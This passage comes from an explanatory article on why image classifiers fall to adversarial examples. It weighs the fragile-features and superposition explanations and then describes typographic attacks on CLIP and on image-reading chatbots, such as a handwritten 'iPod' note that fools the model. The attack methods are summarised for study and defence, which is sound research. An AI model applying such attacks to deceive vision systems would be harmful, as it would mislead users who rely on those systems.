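| Adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

A loss of 18 percentage points on the full ImageNet is large, and we would expect it if adversarial training removes patterns that had been helping.

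Given these results, some of the static in pictures of ordinary networks probably shows patterns to which their units really are sensitive. Olah and colleagues had traced part of the static to the way networks shrink their channels, but the robust and ordinary ResNet-50s shrink their channels in the same way, so this can't be the whole explanation. A regulariser that removes the static makes a better picture but may also remove some of the patterns the unit responds to.

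The clear pictures, though, are evidence only about robust networks. A robust unit that responds to stripes doesn't show that an ordinary unit with a noisy picture also responds to stripes. The pictures also depend on human assumptions, since someone had to decide which changes the network should ignore. Engstrom and colleagues therefore describe robustness as a prior. This prior shapes the network during training rather than the picture afterwards, so the picture is still faithful to the network that produced it.

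Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to filter the photographs themselves. For each CIFAR-10 training photograph, they started from another photograph chosen at random and changed it until its activations in the robust network's last hidden layer matched those of the first. The new image kept the label of the first photograph and contained mainly the features that the robust network used. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way:

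| Training | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

In the control, shown in the last row, images made the same way from an ordinary network gave no protection, so the procedure alone doesn't produce robustness. The third row shows that changing only the photographs can make a network much less fragile, although still far more fragile than one trained against an attacker.

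### Many small pushes on overlapping features

The rival account starts from superposition, in which a layer gives its features overlapping directions because it has more features than units. Suppose that 100 other features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. If an attacker pushes each of them by 0.05, the reading of the target shifts by

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Pushing the target directly by 0.05 would shift it by only 0.05. On ordinary photographs, few features are active at once, and their effects on the target are small or partly cancel. A network can remove the remaining effect by adding a negative constant before the rectifier. With a constant of −0.2, for example, 100 pushes with random signs would usually add up to about 0.05 and be removed, but the attacker's total of 0.5 would leave an activation of 0.3. The next layer receives this false activation as input, and the attacker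 can exploit the overlaps there too.

The attacker gains less if the limit applies to the total length of the pushes instead of to each one. In this example, spreading the pushes over all the features is then only 1.4 times as effective as pushing the target alone.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. When features are rare, the network packs more of them into the same units, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features occurred. They trained 30 such networks and attacked each with a change 10% as long as a typical input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dropped when the features settled into pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

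In the reverse test, adversarial training made the toy networks store fewer features in the same number of units. In one pair of networks, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some of the trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as their number.

Real networks are harder to test because nobody knows their full list of features. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to four versions of ResNet18, one ordinary and three trained against attacks of increasing strength. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they can't think of another explanation.

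Ilyas and colleagues' account offers an alternative explanation. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, fewer features remain to reconstruct, so there will also be less superposition. Dropping fragile features could then both reduce superposition and make the network more robust, even if superposition did not cause the original vulnerability.

In ResNet18's last stage, ordinary photographs activated 126 autoencoder features on average, while photographs altered by a multi-step attack activated 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work by pushing many features at once. But photographs altered by a weaker, single-step attack activated only 128, so activating many extra features can't be the only way to fool a network. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change the superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed.

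### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

If overlaps between features cause the failures, someone who knows the overlaps should be able to predict the attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) began by doing this in a small linear network. Its inputs are amounts of evidence for different classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so they could check that an attack changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

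The network compresses an input x into h = Wx and scores class c by wc · h, where wc is the direction for that class. A change δ to the input raises class k's score relative to class j's by (wk − wj) · Wδ. For a fixed length of δ, this increase is largest when δ points along Wᵀ(wk − wj), so the best attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how closely its direction aligns with wk − wj.

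For example, a network might represent three classes as directions in the space of two units: cat (1, 0), car (0, 1) and text (0.8, −0.6). The best attack for turning a cat into a car moves along (−1, 1). The dot products of this step with the three directions are −1 for cat, 1 for car and −1.4 for text. The attack therefore changes the evidence for text more than the evidence for cat or car, although text is unrelated to both. Someone who looked only at the change to the input would probably take it for noise.

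Real attacks on the small networks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, compared with 0 for random directions. Close agreement was expected, because in a linear network an attack that follows the gradient will nearly always find the direction that the algebra gives. Stevinson and colleagues ran a more informative test by giving the network as many hidden units as classes, so that the directions no longer had to overlap. None of their 1,000 attacks on this network succeeded.

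They also tested whether the arrangement of features explains why attacks work on more than one network. When the inputs were unrelated, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks carried over. When strong correlations between the inputs made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, 98% carried over.

The experiments on photographs used vision transformers trained with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They tested whether the class directions in the final layer could predict how an attack would affect classes other than the correct and target ones. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer, but only 0.16 with ten. However, the two-unit network classified only 58.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, too few for practical use, while the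 ten-unit network classified 89.3% correctly.

Stevinson and colleagues got similar effects without a narrow layer by increasing the penalty on large weights, which made the activations vary along fewer directions. The correlation was 0.14 when 29 directions held most of the variation and 0.79 when six did. They conclude that superposition is "sufficient (though not necessary)" for adversarial vulnerability. The toy networks support the claim of sufficiency well. It is still unclear how much of the fragility of ordinary networks comes from superposition, particularly as these measurements cover only the final layer.

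### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts explain why adversarial changes look like static, why they often work on several networks and why robust networks are easier to interpret. But Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the pattern itself, which a small change to the pixels can reverse, so any network that uses the pattern will inherit the weakness. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how a network represents its features. In their account, the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it its own direction and fragile in one where it overlaps with others.

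Training a network with more units on the same photographs should distinguish the two explanations. If superposition is the main cause, a network with enough units to keep its features apart should resist attacks much better. If the cause is fragile patterns in the photographs, the network should remain easy to fool, because using those patterns still makes it more accurate. The toy experiment with no overlaps supports the first explanation, but its inputs contained no fragile patterns. The filtered CIFAR-10 photographs support the second, since changing only the data improved robustness, but removing features from the data may also have reduced the overlaps between those that remained.

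Another test could compare two networks trained on the same photographs, which should share fragile patterns even if they arrange their features differently. If attacks made for one network still fooled the other despite this difference, that would favour the explanation from Ilyas and colleagues. If the attacks failed, that would favour superposition.

The two accounts also explain the experiment with wrong labels differently. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered photographs contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. That seems to require the new network to have similar overlaps, because a combination that produces "deer" with one set of overlaps may produce nothing in particular with another. Ilyas and colleagues need only assume that the patterns themselves occur in photographs of deer, so they can more easily explain why networks of different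 designs could learn from the same altered images.

The two causes can also occur together. A fragile pattern may be stored in a direction that overlaps with others, which would give the attacker two ways to activate it.

### Fooled by a written word

A feature that people understand well can also cause a failure. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and found units that respond to a thing, drawings of it and its written name. The best-known unit responds to photographs of spiders, pictures of Spider-Man and the word "spider". These units are far from noise, because they group images by subject even when the images have almost no pixels in common.

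The same property makes CLIP easy to fool. Such a unit responds to both spiders and the word "spider", so a later layer can't distinguish them from that unit alone. CLIP gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6% for an image of a Granny Smith apple. When Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%.

Anyone who had seen what activates these units could have predicted the failure, and the attack needs only a pen and paper. We don't need fragile patterns or superposition to explain it. Adversarial training against tiny changes would probably not prevent it, because a sheet of paper changes the pixels far more than that training covers.

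Newer systems still have this weakness to varying degrees. *SCAM* (Westerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collected more than a thousand photographs of objects beside misleading handwritten words and found that the words greatly reduced many models' accuracy. The affected models included chatbots that process images, often using a CLIP-like network, although those with larger language models tended to resist better. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (Hufe and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to components in CLIP's later layers that pass on information about written text. Switching these off made the attacks less effective, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.
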